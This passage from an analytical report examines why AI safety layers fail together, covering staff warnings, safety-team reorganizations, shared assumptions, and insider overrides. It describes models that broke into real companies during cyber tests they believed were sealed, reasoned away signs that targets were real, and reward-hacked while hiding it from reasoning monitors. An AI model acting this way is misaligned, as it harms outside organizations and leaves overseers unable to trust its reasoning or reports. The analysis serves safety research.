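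There are enough sources to show that the worry extends well beyond a few dissidents, but not how widely staff share it, because reporters choose whom to call and worried employees have more reason to answer. People were still talking to a reporter weeks after the October dismissals, but this does not show whether the dismissals stopped anyone from speaking up inside OpenAI, since an employee who trusts the internal channels less may be more willing to speak to the press anonymously.

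The complaint that executives are out of touch is also hard to reconcile with leaders' public statements. Anthropic's alignment lead wrote in September that development was quickly becoming too fast to keep safe, and Sam Altman praised his chief scientist's proposal for industry-wide limits. Perhaps the employees meant that executives understood the general danger but underestimated specific problems with particular models. Structural secrecy would produce that gap, because general warnings are easy to repeat and details tend to be left out of summaries. But executives who knew the details and chose to continue would look much the same to their staff.

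### Safety teams merged or dissolved

OpenAI reorganized its safety work several times between 2024 and 2026. The table draws on TNW's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*, TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) and Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*.

| Date | Change at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| May 2024 | Dissolved the Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI smarter than people, after both its leaders left |
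| October 2024 | Dissolved the AGI Readiness team when its leader resigned |
| February 2026 | Disbanded the Mission Alignment team and moved its seven employees elsewhere |
| July 2026 | Placed its safety teams under a new vice president of research and safety |
| July 2026 | Gave work on catastrophic risks to senior staff in existing teams; OpenAI denies that it disbanded the Preparedness team |

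The Financial Times reported that the last change ended the Preparedness team, which assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks. An OpenAI spokesperson told TNW on August 18, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The company said that research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement reported to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. The newspaper did not withdraw its report, and TNW admitted that it should have asked OpenAI for comment before repeating the claim. In both accounts, senior people in existing teams now handle the separate risks, but the accounts differ on whether a Preparedness team still exists.

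The number of teams a company closes is a poor measure of how much safety it has lost. OpenAI's Mission Alignment team existed to promote the company's mission, and closing it did not necessarily weaken any safety layer. The Superalignment team is a more serious case. OpenAI had promised the team 20% of its computing power, and Jan Leike, one of the team's leaders, later said the company had starved the team of resources, according to *OpenAI: Exodus*. When he left, he wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

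In 2024, Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* described a pattern at technology companies in which executives lose enthusiasm for a safety team and gradually cut its funding. After the team's members complain in public, the company dissolves the team and declares its work everyone's responsibility. OpenAI's Superalignment team roughly fits this pattern. OpenAI's 2026 changes might not, because their stated aim was to give safety staff more influence.

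Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told employees that safety work should have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches. A team that sees a model only just before release can do little except approve it or object, and by then an objection is hard to act on. TNW adds that a central risk team can become a place where people file warnings without acting on them, while specialists who work beside the engineers are closer to the problem. Critics respond that a safety team inside the research organization is less independent and has less power to delay a product.

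The Challenger case supports arguments both for and against separating safety staff from engineering teams. NASA had a separate safety staff, but the Presidential Commission was surprised that no witness mentioned it in many hours of testimony. Nobody invited a safety representative to the teleconference on the evening before the launch. Because the safety staff were separate, they had no part in the decision. The engineers who worked directly on the boosters understood the danger and argued against the launch, but they answered to managers who could overrule them.

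Putting specialists inside product and research teams therefore helps with the early steps of a warning, because they see problems sooner and colleagues are more likely to trust them. It helps less with the last two steps, which depend on who can stop a launch or a training run. A developer could keep its specialists inside those teams and let them take objections to someone outside the research and product chain who has the power to halt the work. Barkett and colleagues recommend a similar system, in which staff would put safety objections on record, managers would have to answer in writing, and the objections would go up through people who are not responsible for the release date. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a wider range of disasters, also recommends senior safety roles and rewards for habitual critics.

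OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra in September is some evidence for Chen's position, since Jain announced it two months after the merger. It shows that safety staff inside the research organization can prevail when executives are already worried. The structure is weaker when executives don't want to hear a warning, because if the reporting lines that Chen and the spokesperson described are still in place, warnings about cyberattacks, biological weapons and self-improvement all go through Jain and then to the research leadership.

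### What a staff survey could measure

Letters and anonymous interviews come from people who chose to speak. A survey of safety culture would put the same questions to everyone, including those who are satisfied or afraid. It could ask whether employees had noticed a safety problem in the past three months, reported it, received an answer and seen anything change. If 200 people noticed a problem and only 40 reported it, the company should look for fear or unclear rules. If 150 of the 200 reported it and only 10 saw a change, the problem would more likely lie with the managers who received the reports.

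Separate results for the alignment, monitoring and security teams would show whether warnings about all three were failing at the same point. But some of these teams are small, so employees may worry that their answers will identify them. An outside body could collect the answers and give the company only totals, combining the smallest teams. Repeating the survey would show whether reporting had fallen after an event such as the October dismissals. A survey can't measure the first step, noticing a problem, because people can't report what they missed. To measure that, a developer would have to plant harmless faults and count how many its staff find.

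## Shared staff, suppliers and assumptions

Planted faults only test staff on problems that somebody has already thought of. If everyone at a company wrongly believes that a test network is sealed off from the internet, nobody will report the open connection or think to plant a fault there. A mistaken belief like this can disable two safeguards at once, even when the people running them are careful and have plenty of time. Faulty equipment that both safeguards use can do the same. Some of the clearest evidence that people working separately make the same mistakes comes from a software experiment in the 1980s.

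### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether programs written independently also fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 versions of one program from the same specification. The program used simulated radar data to determine whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Knight and Leveson told the students not to discuss the work with each other, and accepted a program only after it had passed 200 random tests. They then ran all 27 versions on a million new inputs and compared their outputs with those of a heavily tested reference program.

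The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs. If the failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed on the same input about 126 times. They actually did so 1,255 times, and eight programs failed together on two inputs.

Version 20, from Irvine, failed on all 323 inputs that version 8, from Virginia, got wrong. If their failures had been unrelated, fewer than one shared failure would be expected across the million inputs. Version 20 would therefore have been useless as a backup for version 8, even though it was right more than 99.9% of the time.

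The shared mistakes were mostly subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which works in theory but can go wrong when a computer rounds the numbers. Others forgot one of the two ways three points can lie on a straight line. About half of all the faults involved two or more programs. Knight and Leveson suggested that programs share faults because some parts of a problem are harder for everyone, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model, or because testing removes one-off slips but leaves common misconceptions. If the second explanation is right, testing improves each program but makes the remaining failures more alike.

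Similar training may have contributed to the shared mistakes, but the experiment does not show how much, because it did not compare similarly trained teams with differently trained ones. Most of the students had taken several courses in mathematics and computer science, and the cosine mistake came from a poor grasp of how computers handle numbers. But Knight and Leveson denied that the programmers had similar backgrounds. Those with degrees had studied subjects from mathematics to biology, and the most experienced real-time programmer, who had worked at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, made several of the same mistakes as others. The experiment does show that keeping teams apart is not enough to prevent shared mistakes when they face the same hard problem.

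Some supporters of multi-version programming attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson accused them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* of making inaccurate statements about it. The experiment tested one small problem, and the original paper left open whether the result would hold for others. All 27 students did the same job, whereas an AI company's alignment and security teams do different ones, so the teams' mistakes should overlap less. The teams may still share an assumption about the model or the network they both work with.

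### A test that both companies thought was sealed

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, found a mistake of this kind after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. It searched the records of 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 30, 2026) reported three incidents, across six runs, in which Claude broke into the systems of real organizations. All three incidents involved hacking tests built by Irregular, a company that assesses models for security risks.

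Each test asked Claude to find a piece of information hidden on a fictional company's network. The prompt described the environment as a simulation with no internet access. The test machines were actually connected to the internet, and neither company knew.

| Model | Runs | What it did outside the test | How it responded to signs that the systems were real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | Attacked a company that shared the fictional target's name, and reached several hundred rows of its data | Recognized that the company was real and continued |
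| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | Published a malicious software package that ran on 15 outside systems, then used one security firm's credentials | Considered that the internet might be real, then decided it was simulated |
| Internal research model | 1 | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Stopped once it concluded that the target was real |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | Broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task | Anthropic has made only a preliminary assessment |

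The last row shows a fourth incident, from January, which the first search missed. Anthropic found it in August and disclosed it in September, which brought the total to seven runs. The company had stopped all its hacking tests on July 23, the day its review began, and notified Irregular and the three organizations then known to be affected on July 27. The two organizations it managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions.

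Both companies believed the network was sealed, which undermined containment because they had little reason to check. Anthropic says that testing every route to the internet beforehand, or watching the runs live, would have helped expose the problem sooner. The prompt also passed this belief on to the models. They still had their safety training, which might have made them hesitate before attacking a real company, but according to the prompt, no real company was within reach. That statement would have been true and harmless if the network had been sealed, so it became dangerous exactly when containment failed.

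Runs that reached the internet also didn't measure how well a model could attack a simulated network, which is what Irregular had designed the test to show. They were hard to interpret as evidence about alignment too, because a model that attacks a real company might be indifferent to the harm or might have believed the prompt.

Anthropic has since asked its testing partners to word such prompts as instructions. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, August 31, 2026) recommends telling the model that it should not access the internet, instead of that it can't. This small change makes the layers less dependent on each other. An instruction still applies if somebody has left the connection open, so the model's training may still work when containment has failed.

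### How much the false belief explains

In July, Anthropic said the incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. By September, it thought this had been too generous to its models. In a longer assessment, Anthropic described recklessness in pursuing a task and biased reasoning, in which a model explains away evidence that it should stop.

The researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the results that the model had received during the incident, one at a time and without the earlier context. The copies judged that 79% of the results probably came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly identified evidence of real systems in only three cases, about 1% of its actions. The two figures are not fully comparable, because the researchers asked the copies directly whether each result was real, and nobody had asked the original. But that difference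 is unlikely to explain all of such a large gap.

When the researchers edited the record to make it clearer that the internet was real, Mythos 5 more often said it was real but behaved much the same. Only an unambiguous statement that it had reached a live system on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by its original route. Opus 4.7 had already recognized that its target was real, though it assumed the company was part of the exercise. So the false statement in the prompt can't fully explain the models' conduct. Their alignment was already weak, and the mistake about the network exposed real companies to it. Anthropic still believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the tests had been isolated as intended.

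The false belief could also have passed from the model to a monitor. Anthropic ran its newer monitors on the records of the three incidents it had studied in depth. The monitors that block actions as they happen caught this behavior reliably, but those that read a model's reasoning afterward missed the Mythos 5 incident because they accepted the model's written claim that everything was simulated. The copies of Mythos 5 had been better at recognizing real systems when they saw the evidence without the original model's interpretation. A checker's independence may therefore depend as much on what it reads as on who built it.

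### One supplier and four developers

Irregular also tested models for Anthropic's competitors. According to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026), models from Meta and OpenAI broke into outside organizations during Irregular's tests too. In September, Google confirmed that Gemini models had got into three companies' systems in May during another Irregular test (Kerns, 2026, *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*). The four developers had separate security teams and networks, but each relied on the same outside firm to keep a test contained.

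Google learned of its incidents at the end of July and decided that they did not require public disclosure, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026). Google's stated reasons were that its model had not harmed the companies and had ended each intrusion once it determined that the systems were real, according to press coverage collected in Willison's *20 posts tagged "accidental-cyberattacks"* (2026).

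In one test, the name Irregular invented for the target happened to match a real website's domain. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models both attacked a real site after such a mix-up, much as students at two universities had made the same mistakes about angles. A handful of runs in a misleading setup is weak evidence about models in general, but it is a reason not to assume that models from rival companies will fail independently.

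The companies divide the responsibility differently. A Meta spokesperson blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular", and *Anthropic says its Claude models hacked three real companies during internal testing* (Nolan, 2026) also attributes the error to Irregular. Anthropic described a misunderstanding between itself and Irregular, said that both could have reviewed the records more thoroughly, and promised to handle the repairs as if it alone were responsible. A month later, it acknowledged that it had relied largely on one layer of defense, the configuration of the test environment.

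Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* says the company unintentionally left internet access on and attributes the clash of names to human oversight. It also calls for clearer agreement with customers about how each test is set up. Irregular traces the problem to a single test scenario, whereas Anthropic says each of its three July incidents involved a different one. This difference may arise because Irregular's account concentrates on the clash of names, but that clash can't explain the malicious package. Neither account says which company was supposed to confirm that the connection was closed.

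Some critics would not accept that careful people could make this mistake. Matthew Mittelsteadt, a security expert at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, told Semafor that preventing internet access during tests is a matter of "basic control measures". Irregular may also have been under some production pressure, since it says it typically has 48 to 72 hours to complete a round of tests with thousands of simulations. But the incidents began in January and nobody noticed until July, so the mistake persisted through more than one round of testing.

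Anthropic's wider security work in the same months is better evidence that a shared assumption can mislead careful people. In April it began a company-wide effort to strengthen its defenses, moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused most new product features. The extra people worked on the systems they thought were dangerous, and the effort still missed tests run by outside firms. Anthropic explains that a test containing only fictional companies can look low-risk because nothing inside it is real.

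### Tests that rely on containment alone

Developers have a good reason to test models with reduced safeguards. A criminal might get around a model's safeguards, so the developer needs to know what the model could do without them. In the Irregular tests, Claude ran without the usual filters against hacking or the monitoring Anthropic uses to prevent misuse. It kept its safety training, but its assigned task was to attack something, so that training could not simply make it refuse to hack.

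Suppose alignment, monitoring and containment each fail 10% of the time, independently of one another. All three then fail together one time in a thousand. If a developer runs a test with monitoring switched off and a task where alignment offers no protection, harm occurs whenever containment fails, which is one time in ten. The risk is a hundred times higher, even though containment is as good as before. In the covariance formula, such a test is a state in which two of the failure probabilities are close to one.

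This is an extreme case, since alignment did lead one of Anthropic's models to stop. But it explains why a network setting that might have been a minor fault around a finished product became the main cause of these break-ins. Ram Varadarajan, chief executive of the security company Acalvio, argues in Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking* that if only the test environment keeps a test safe, the weak point is the environment, not the model. Anthropic similarly says that such testing is safe only with proper containment.

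Irregular argues that hacking tests are hard to monitor. The model is supposed to carry out attacks, so ordinary monitoring tools constantly flag legitimate work. The incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. Anthropic generally checked a sample of runs afterward, but this doesn't help much either. With six bad runs among 141,006, a random 1% sample would have only a 6% chance of including any of them. Even a 10% sample would miss them all more than half the time.

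Checking a test's internet connection is far easier than judging the model's behavior. In a test that should be sealed, any outside contact is wrong, whatever the model intended, and one check before the run could have found the open connection. Anthropic now asks its partners to make that check before every test and to monitor continuously. Irregular's objection is stronger for tests that need the internet to be realistic, because a tool then has to tell permitted contact from forbidden contact. Semafor reported, citing a person familiar with the matter, that after the incidents Irregular cut off internet access entirely until it had a new process for keeping models contained.

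### A penalty that reached the model's reasoning

A single training error can also damage two layers, as Google found with its Gemini models. Developers often penalize a model during training for taking shortcuts, such as tricking a test instead of solving the problem. In one training run, Google accidentally applied this penalty to the model's written reasoning as well. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) uses the case to explain why Google does not penalize a model's written reasoning.

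A model can avoid such a penalty by giving up the shortcut or by taking it without mentioning it. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning over the run, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

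Suppose the model took 1,000 shortcuts at the start of training, 112 of them silently. If shortcuts grew by the same 26% as the signs of them, it would take 1,260 by the end, about 459 of them silently. Someone who monitored the training by reading what the model wrote would think that cheating had dropped by more than half, although it would have risen by about a quarter and silent cheating would have roughly quadrupled.

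The alignment layer was weaker because the penalty had not stopped the shortcuts, and monitoring was weaker because the reasoning now revealed fewer of them. Investigators also lose evidence. Anthropic mainly studied its own incidents by reading what the models had done and the reasons they gave, which works badly with a model that has learned to leave things out.

Google has some evidence that the misplaced penalty was responsible. In a comparable run where the penalty could no longer depend on the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. The run with the error was small and did not contribute to any released model, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere. By spring 2026, Anthropic had found that a fraction of its training runs had also accidentally trained on a model's reasoning. It traced the problem to several faulty settings in its training software, and in April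 it froze changes to its training environments for about a month while it rebuilt the system.

### AI models as shared staff

AI models now do much of the work of building and checking safeguards. In an October 2026 securities filing, Anthropic reported that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. OpenAI expects models to do most security work. Anthropic also uses its models to look for weaknesses in its sandboxes and to grade the results of alignment experiments. When Anthropic widened its search for incidents to about 481 million records, Claude reviewed the 9.2 million flagged by a first scan. At Anthropic, one family of models therefore works on all three layers, so a flaw shared by those models could weaken all of them. METR's use of an OpenAI model to investigate OpenAI's agents raises a similar concern.

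Two copies of one model may share more blind spots than two of Knight and Leveson's students did. If both copies always missed the same flaws in a sandbox, the second would add nothing. Real copies will overlap less than that, because their answers vary and depend on what each copy was given. Mythos 5 was much better at recognizing real systems when it was given the evidence without its earlier reasoning, so a developer might get a more independent check just by withholding the first copy's conclusions from the second.

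Model updates are another possible common cause of failure. A company can switch every coding and reviewing tool to a new model at once, whereas it rarely replaces all its engineers in a day. If the new model is worse at noticing some kind of network flaw, it may write more of these flaws and catch fewer. A model trying to weaken a safeguard would also have an easier time if copies of it reviewed the work. Anthropic found no coordination between models and no attempts to evade oversight in its four incidents, although OpenAI's agents cooperated across separate tests in July.

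Using AI models could also make layers more independent. A model and a person probably make different kinds of mistakes, so a model that checks an engineer's work may catch things a colleague with the same training would miss. Models can also read far more than people can. Anthropic's review found the first three incidents within two days, after staff had overlooked them for months. Anthropic also discovered that some human reviewers had dismissed correct automated warnings about flawed training environments as false alarms.

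Most of the evidence needed to weigh these effects is missing. The 90% figure covers all of Anthropic's code and doesn't show how much of that code was for safeguards, or how closely engineers checked that part. No developer appears to have published how often a model overlooks faults in safeguards built by copies of itself, compared with faults introduced by people or by other companies' models.

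A variation on Knight and Leveson's experiment could supply some of these numbers. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that AI has made programs so cheap to write that people are again experimenting with many versions of the same one. A developer could ask copies of its own model, models from other companies and human engineers to write the same sandbox component, then count how often the versions fail on the same inputs. It could also have each group review all the faulty versions. If Claude missed Claude's mistakes much more often than other reviewers did, Anthropic would have a good reason to have a person or another company's model review Claude's code.

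## Insiders who override or evade restrictions

Careful code review adds little if somebody can skip it, and an insider may be able to do that alone. An override is any decision or act by which an insider sets a restriction aside, whether or not she has the authority to do so. She may want to save time or make money, or a model may have persuaded her.

### Four kinds of insider act

| Insider act | Who acts | Layers it can remove | Who could notice |
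|---|---|---|---|
| Authorized override | An executive or manager | Every layer under that person's authority | Staff who carry out the order; the board or a partner company, if someone tells them |
| Unauthorized change | An employee or contractor who can alter a live system | Usually the layer whose settings that person can reach | Code reviewers, whoever keeps the record of changes, or users |
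| Theft or leakage | Anyone who can copy a model or share access to it | Monitoring and containment, if the model's weights leave the company; alignment too, if the new holder retrains it | Security staff who watch what leaves the network, or a vendor |
| Routine exemption | A team that keeps repeating a temporary exception | The exempted layer, whenever the exception applies | Everyone nearby, though they may no longer see it as a breach |

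Of the four, only theft usually involves bad intentions. The nuclear security specialists Matthew Bunn and Scott Sagan think organizations give too little attention to the other three. In *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (2014), they collected failures from nuclear sites, banks, armies and intelligence agencies. They point out that the International Atomic Energy Agency defines an insider as an adversary, which leaves out people who do something dangerous for reasons they think are good. They also quote a security expert who considers careless employees a bigger threat than malicious ones.

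Like other studies of past failures, the guide cannot show how often insiders try. The public cases from AI companies have the same limitation, and there are far fewer of them.

### Microsoft's test of GPT-4 in India

Developers authorize overrides openly when they test a model with reduced safeguards. A reported test of GPT-4 in India is harder to classify. Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint Deployment Safety Board, whose processes Microsoft dates to 2021. The two companies agreed on capability levels that would trigger a review before a model's first release, and Microsoft lists GPT-4 among the models that went through the process.

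Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* (2026) summarizes a magazine investigation that found Microsoft had tested GPT-4 on Bing users in India in 2022, without clearance from the joint board and against OpenAI's advice. Microsoft denied that the test used GPT-4, then later confirmed it. In February 2023 the company had told Semafor that it began testing a chat feature based on earlier models in India in late 2020. That statement could be accurate if Microsoft later moved the test to GPT-4.

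The accounts of what OpenAI knew about the test are hard to reconcile. According to Madhyamam, OpenAI's leadership did not know about it at the time. But if OpenAI advised against the test, somebody there knew that Microsoft was considering it. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarizes an excerpt from a book by the reporter Keach Hagey, says that Altman failed to tell OpenAI's board about the test. It also says he told the board that the joint committee had approved three additions to GPT-4, when it had approved only one. If the insiders' accounts that Hagey relied on are right, the directors could not have noticed either problem from what Altman told them.

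Microsoft was supposed to get the joint board's approval, but nothing in the release process enforced that rule. Because Microsoft ran Bing, it could release the model to users without the board's agreement, even though a board shared by two companies should be harder to overrule than one company's own committee. Skipping the review weakened the alignment layer because Microsoft gave up a chance to catch bad behavior before the public encountered it. The case is not evidence that monitoring or containment failed, and none of these accounts describes harm to users in India. It is unclear who at Microsoft approved the test, and therefore whether that person had the authority to do so under the company's rules.

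### Two changes to Grok's instructions

In 2025, xAI twice blamed an unauthorized change for the behavior of its chatbot, Grok. Both changes affected the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a user's question. In February, someone added an instruction to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk, xAI's owner, or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI co-founder said an employee had made the change without asking anyone.

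The May change was much more noticeable. Grok began telling users of the social network X about "white genocide" in South Africa, whatever they had asked. One user who asked about a baseball player's salary got an answer about "white genocide", according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*. The replies stopped within a few hours. More than a day after reporters began asking about it, xAI said that someone had changed the prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14.

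xAI already required a review of such changes. In a statement quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025), the company said that this process "was circumvented in this incident" and promised additional checks. It also published Grok's system prompts, so outsiders can now look for odd instructions (The Decoder, 2025).

These incidents show that one person could change how a widely used model behaved even though review was required. Users noticed the May change because the answers were public and absurd. They would probably have taken much longer to notice a slight bias in answers about one company or politician.

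The incidents do not show that the same person could have turned off monitoring or copied the model. Outsiders also cannot check whether the May change was really unauthorized. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* notes that xAI did not say what happened to the staff involved. Whether the change was authorized matters for prevention, since tighter access controls would stop a junior employee acting alone but not an executive with the right to order the change.

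### Stolen documents and leaked access

In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. According to the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, Ding uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to his personal account between about May 2022 and April 2023. During that time he was in talks to become chief technology officer of one company in China and was founding another. He resigned from Google in December 2023, less than two weeks after downloading the files to his own computer.

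Ding, the engineer in Axios' *Ex-Google engineer found guilty of stealing AI secrets for China* (2026), took material for roughly a year while he worked at Google. A Google executive quoted in the article said the verdict sent a clear message that stealing trade secrets has serious consequences. Prosecution may deter future thefts, but in this case it came long after the documents were taken.

The documents Ding took described Google's chips and the software that runs its AI supercomputers, and the charges did not concern a model's weights. Such documents could help a rival build a data center, but they would not give it a working model. Someone who stole the weights could run the model outside its developer's monitoring and network barriers, and could train away its safeguards against doing harm. The Ding case is therefore good evidence that an insider can take valuable secrets from a large,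 well-funded company, but only indirect evidence about the safety layers around a model.

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, and limited it to selected organizations because of its skill at finding software flaws. A small private group reportedly began using it without authorization the same day. The group got in partly because one member worked as a contractor for Anthropic, according to Bloomberg reporting relayed by Fortune (2026). It was still using the model about two weeks later, though not for cyberattacks. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorized access through a vendor's environment. VPNCentral's *Unauthorized users reportedly accessed Anthropic's restricted Mythos cyber model through vendor environment* (2026) adds that the company had seen no evidence of a problem beyond that environment.

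If the reports are right, the group got around the limit on who could use Mythos, which is a form of containment. The model still had its safety training, and Anthropic could in principle monitor the group's requests and cut off its access, which a developer can't do when someone runs stolen weights. Monitoring may also have failed, since Anthropic's statement leaves unclear whether it noticed the group before reporters did. The leak shows that a developer's insiders include people hired by other organizations to work on systems the developer does not run.

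### Exemptions that become permanent

On a visit to a Russian nuclear institute in the mid-2000s, Bunn saw an American radiation monitor and a less sensitive Russian one in the hallway leading to a vault of weapons-grade material. On Thursdays, work on medical isotopes in the building next door set off the American monitor, so the staff turned it off for the day.

If the institute worked five days a week, a thief who didn't know about the arrangement and picked a day at random would have met the American monitor four times out of five. An employee could have avoided it by choosing a Thursday. As Bunn and Sagan point out, every insider knew about the practice, which made the monitor largely pointless against the people best placed to steal.

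The institute's exception had a sensible reason, and nobody had to hide it. NASA's six consecutive launch waivers before the Challenger disaster also followed its procedures. People who see an exception like this every week have trouble noticing it because they have learned to expect no harm from it. A new employee or a visitor is more likely to ask about it.

AI companies have similar arrangements, although there is little public evidence of them. For example, Jasmine Wang says OpenAI failed to withdraw access to an executive's email, and the agents shared a login to the company's package service. A company can find such permissions by listing every exception in force, with its start date, the reason for it and the person who last renewed it, and should end any exception that nobody can explain.

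### Why one insider can defeat several layers

Shared administrator rights are one reason an insider can defeat several safety layers at once. It is convenient to let the same few engineers manage the sandboxes, the monitoring system and the logs of both, but anyone with those rights can then open a sandbox, turn off the alerts and alter the logs. OpenAI's July incident shows how close together these powers can be. The secrets that agents read on the company's network included credentials for the security monitoring tool, which would have been just as useful to a dishonest employee.

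Executives usually lack the technical rights to override restrictions, but they can give orders to people who have them. If the head of research can tell the safety team to shorten its tests and the security team to open a network route, both layers depend on that person's judgment. Even rare orders of this kind can account for most of the risk, because adding more layers under the same person doesn't protect against them.

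Insiders also know what their colleagues monitor. Robert Hanssen, an FBI counterintelligence analyst who spied for Russia, could search the bureau's internal database for his own name to see whether anyone was investigating him. A monitoring engineer at an AI company knows which activity triggers an alert and which runs nobody samples for review. Bunn and Sagan recommend especially strict review of the people who know most about an organization's defenses against insiders.

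Screening employees before hiring them helps less than managers tend to assume, because some insiders turn dishonest years after they join and others act under threats to their families. Colleagues often see signs of trouble. In one study of computer sabotage that Bunn and Sagan cite, supervisors or coworkers had already noticed worrying behavior by 97% of the insiders, but their organizations had ignored it. Managers cannot use that figure to decide whom to suspect, because the study did not count the employees who behaved in worrying ways but sabotaged nothing.

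### When more guards mean less security

Hiring more people to watch untrustworthy insiders is a natural response, but it could increase the danger. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, warned of this after US officials and experts responded to the September 11 attacks by calling for more guards at nuclear sites.

Every extra guard is a potential insider. Spare aircraft engines pose a similar problem, because a spare keeps the plane flying if another engine stops, but any engine can catch fire and destroy the plane. If each guard has a 1% chance of working for the attackers, a force of five has a 4.9% chance of including at least one who does, and a force of twenty has an 18% chance. After death threats against Indira Gandhi, India's prime minister, officials posted extra security staff at her residence. In October 1984, two of her guards, one of them newly added, assassinated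 her.

Guards may also do less when they think others will do the work. Before an Army officer killed 13 people at Fort Hood, Texas, in 2009, two offices of an FBI-led task force each wrongly believed that the other was monitoring his emails with a suspected terrorist.

Sagan's third concern was that people who feel well protected become overconfident and take more risks. A developer that has doubled its monitoring staff might decide it can now run a more dangerous test.

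*How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) uses a computer simulation to model these effects. Potential insiders made security fall after an initial rise, and shirking made the fall worse. Overconfidence did not reduce security by itself but left the system more exposed to insiders. An earlier version of the paper states the assumption that the organization's capacity to supervise its guards stays fixed as their number grows. The simulation shows that Sagan's mechanism can work under that assumption, but it includes no measurements of real guards.

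Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, agreed that guards are not interchangeable parts but questioned how strong the effects are. In Sagan's illustration of shirking, a lone guard is 75% effective and each additional guard subtracts 15 percentage points from everyone's effectiveness. Bunn instead tried multiplying everyone's effectiveness by 0.85 for each additional guard. The table shows the chance that at least one guard stops an attack, assuming their successes are otherwise independent.

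| Number of guards | Subtract 15 points per added guard | Multiply by 0.85 per added guard |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% |

With subtraction, a third guard does slight harm and a sixth makes the force useless. With multiplication, extra guards stop helping after the fourth or fifth but do little damage. Bunn found multiplication more plausible, since many sites employ large guard forces that have evidently not collapsed. He also said no public data showed which curve was right, and proposed collecting some from mock attacks.

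Apostolakis (2004), in *Redundancy and nuclear security*, doubted that redundancy was a useful way to think about nuclear security. A spare pump can fully replace another pump, but one guard usually cannot do the job of a whole force. This objection is weaker for an AI company, where a single engineer on duty may well be able to stop a training run.

The risk that additional people pose to a developer depends largely on what they can do. An analyst who can read monitoring records and raise an alarm might leak something or leave the work to others, but she cannot open a sandbox, whereas an administrator can. A company can therefore add many people to monitor its systems while letting only a few change a safeguard.

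### Two-person control and separated duties

Bunn's other reply to Sagan was that a larger force allows two people to be present wherever one insider could cause a catastrophe. Armed forces routinely use this practice, called two-person control, for handling nuclear weapons. If each person has an independent 1% chance of being dishonest, the chance that both are is one in 10,000.

Separation of duties divides a process so that no one person controls all of it. For example, one engineer writes a change to the monitoring system, another approves it and a third installs it, while a different team keeps a record that none of them can edit. This helps against mistakes as well as dishonesty, because each person can check the previous person's work. The software has to enforce the arrangement, so that a change cannot take effect without approval. At xAI, a change could evidently take effect without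 the required review.

Both methods fail when something affects all the people involved. The vault of the Northern Bank in Belfast opened only if two managers worked together, but in 2004 thieves took the families of two managers hostage and stole £26 million. Insiders may also conspire. In a survey of nuclear security experts, none rated a group of insiders as a highly credible threat, yet groups committed about 10% of the insider crimes in one database that Bunn and Sagan cite.

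In a company, the most common shared influence is a boss. As an example with invented numbers, suppose two people must both approve any request to loosen a safeguard. Left alone, each approves 5% of dangerous requests, independently of the other. For 2% of dangerous requests, an executive orders approval, and everyone who reports to her obeys.

| Who must approve | Dangerous requests that get through |
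|---|---|
| One person who reports to the executive | 6.9% |
| Two people who both report to her | 2.2% |
| Three people who all report to her | 2.0% |
| Two people, one of whom reports to someone else | 0.35% |

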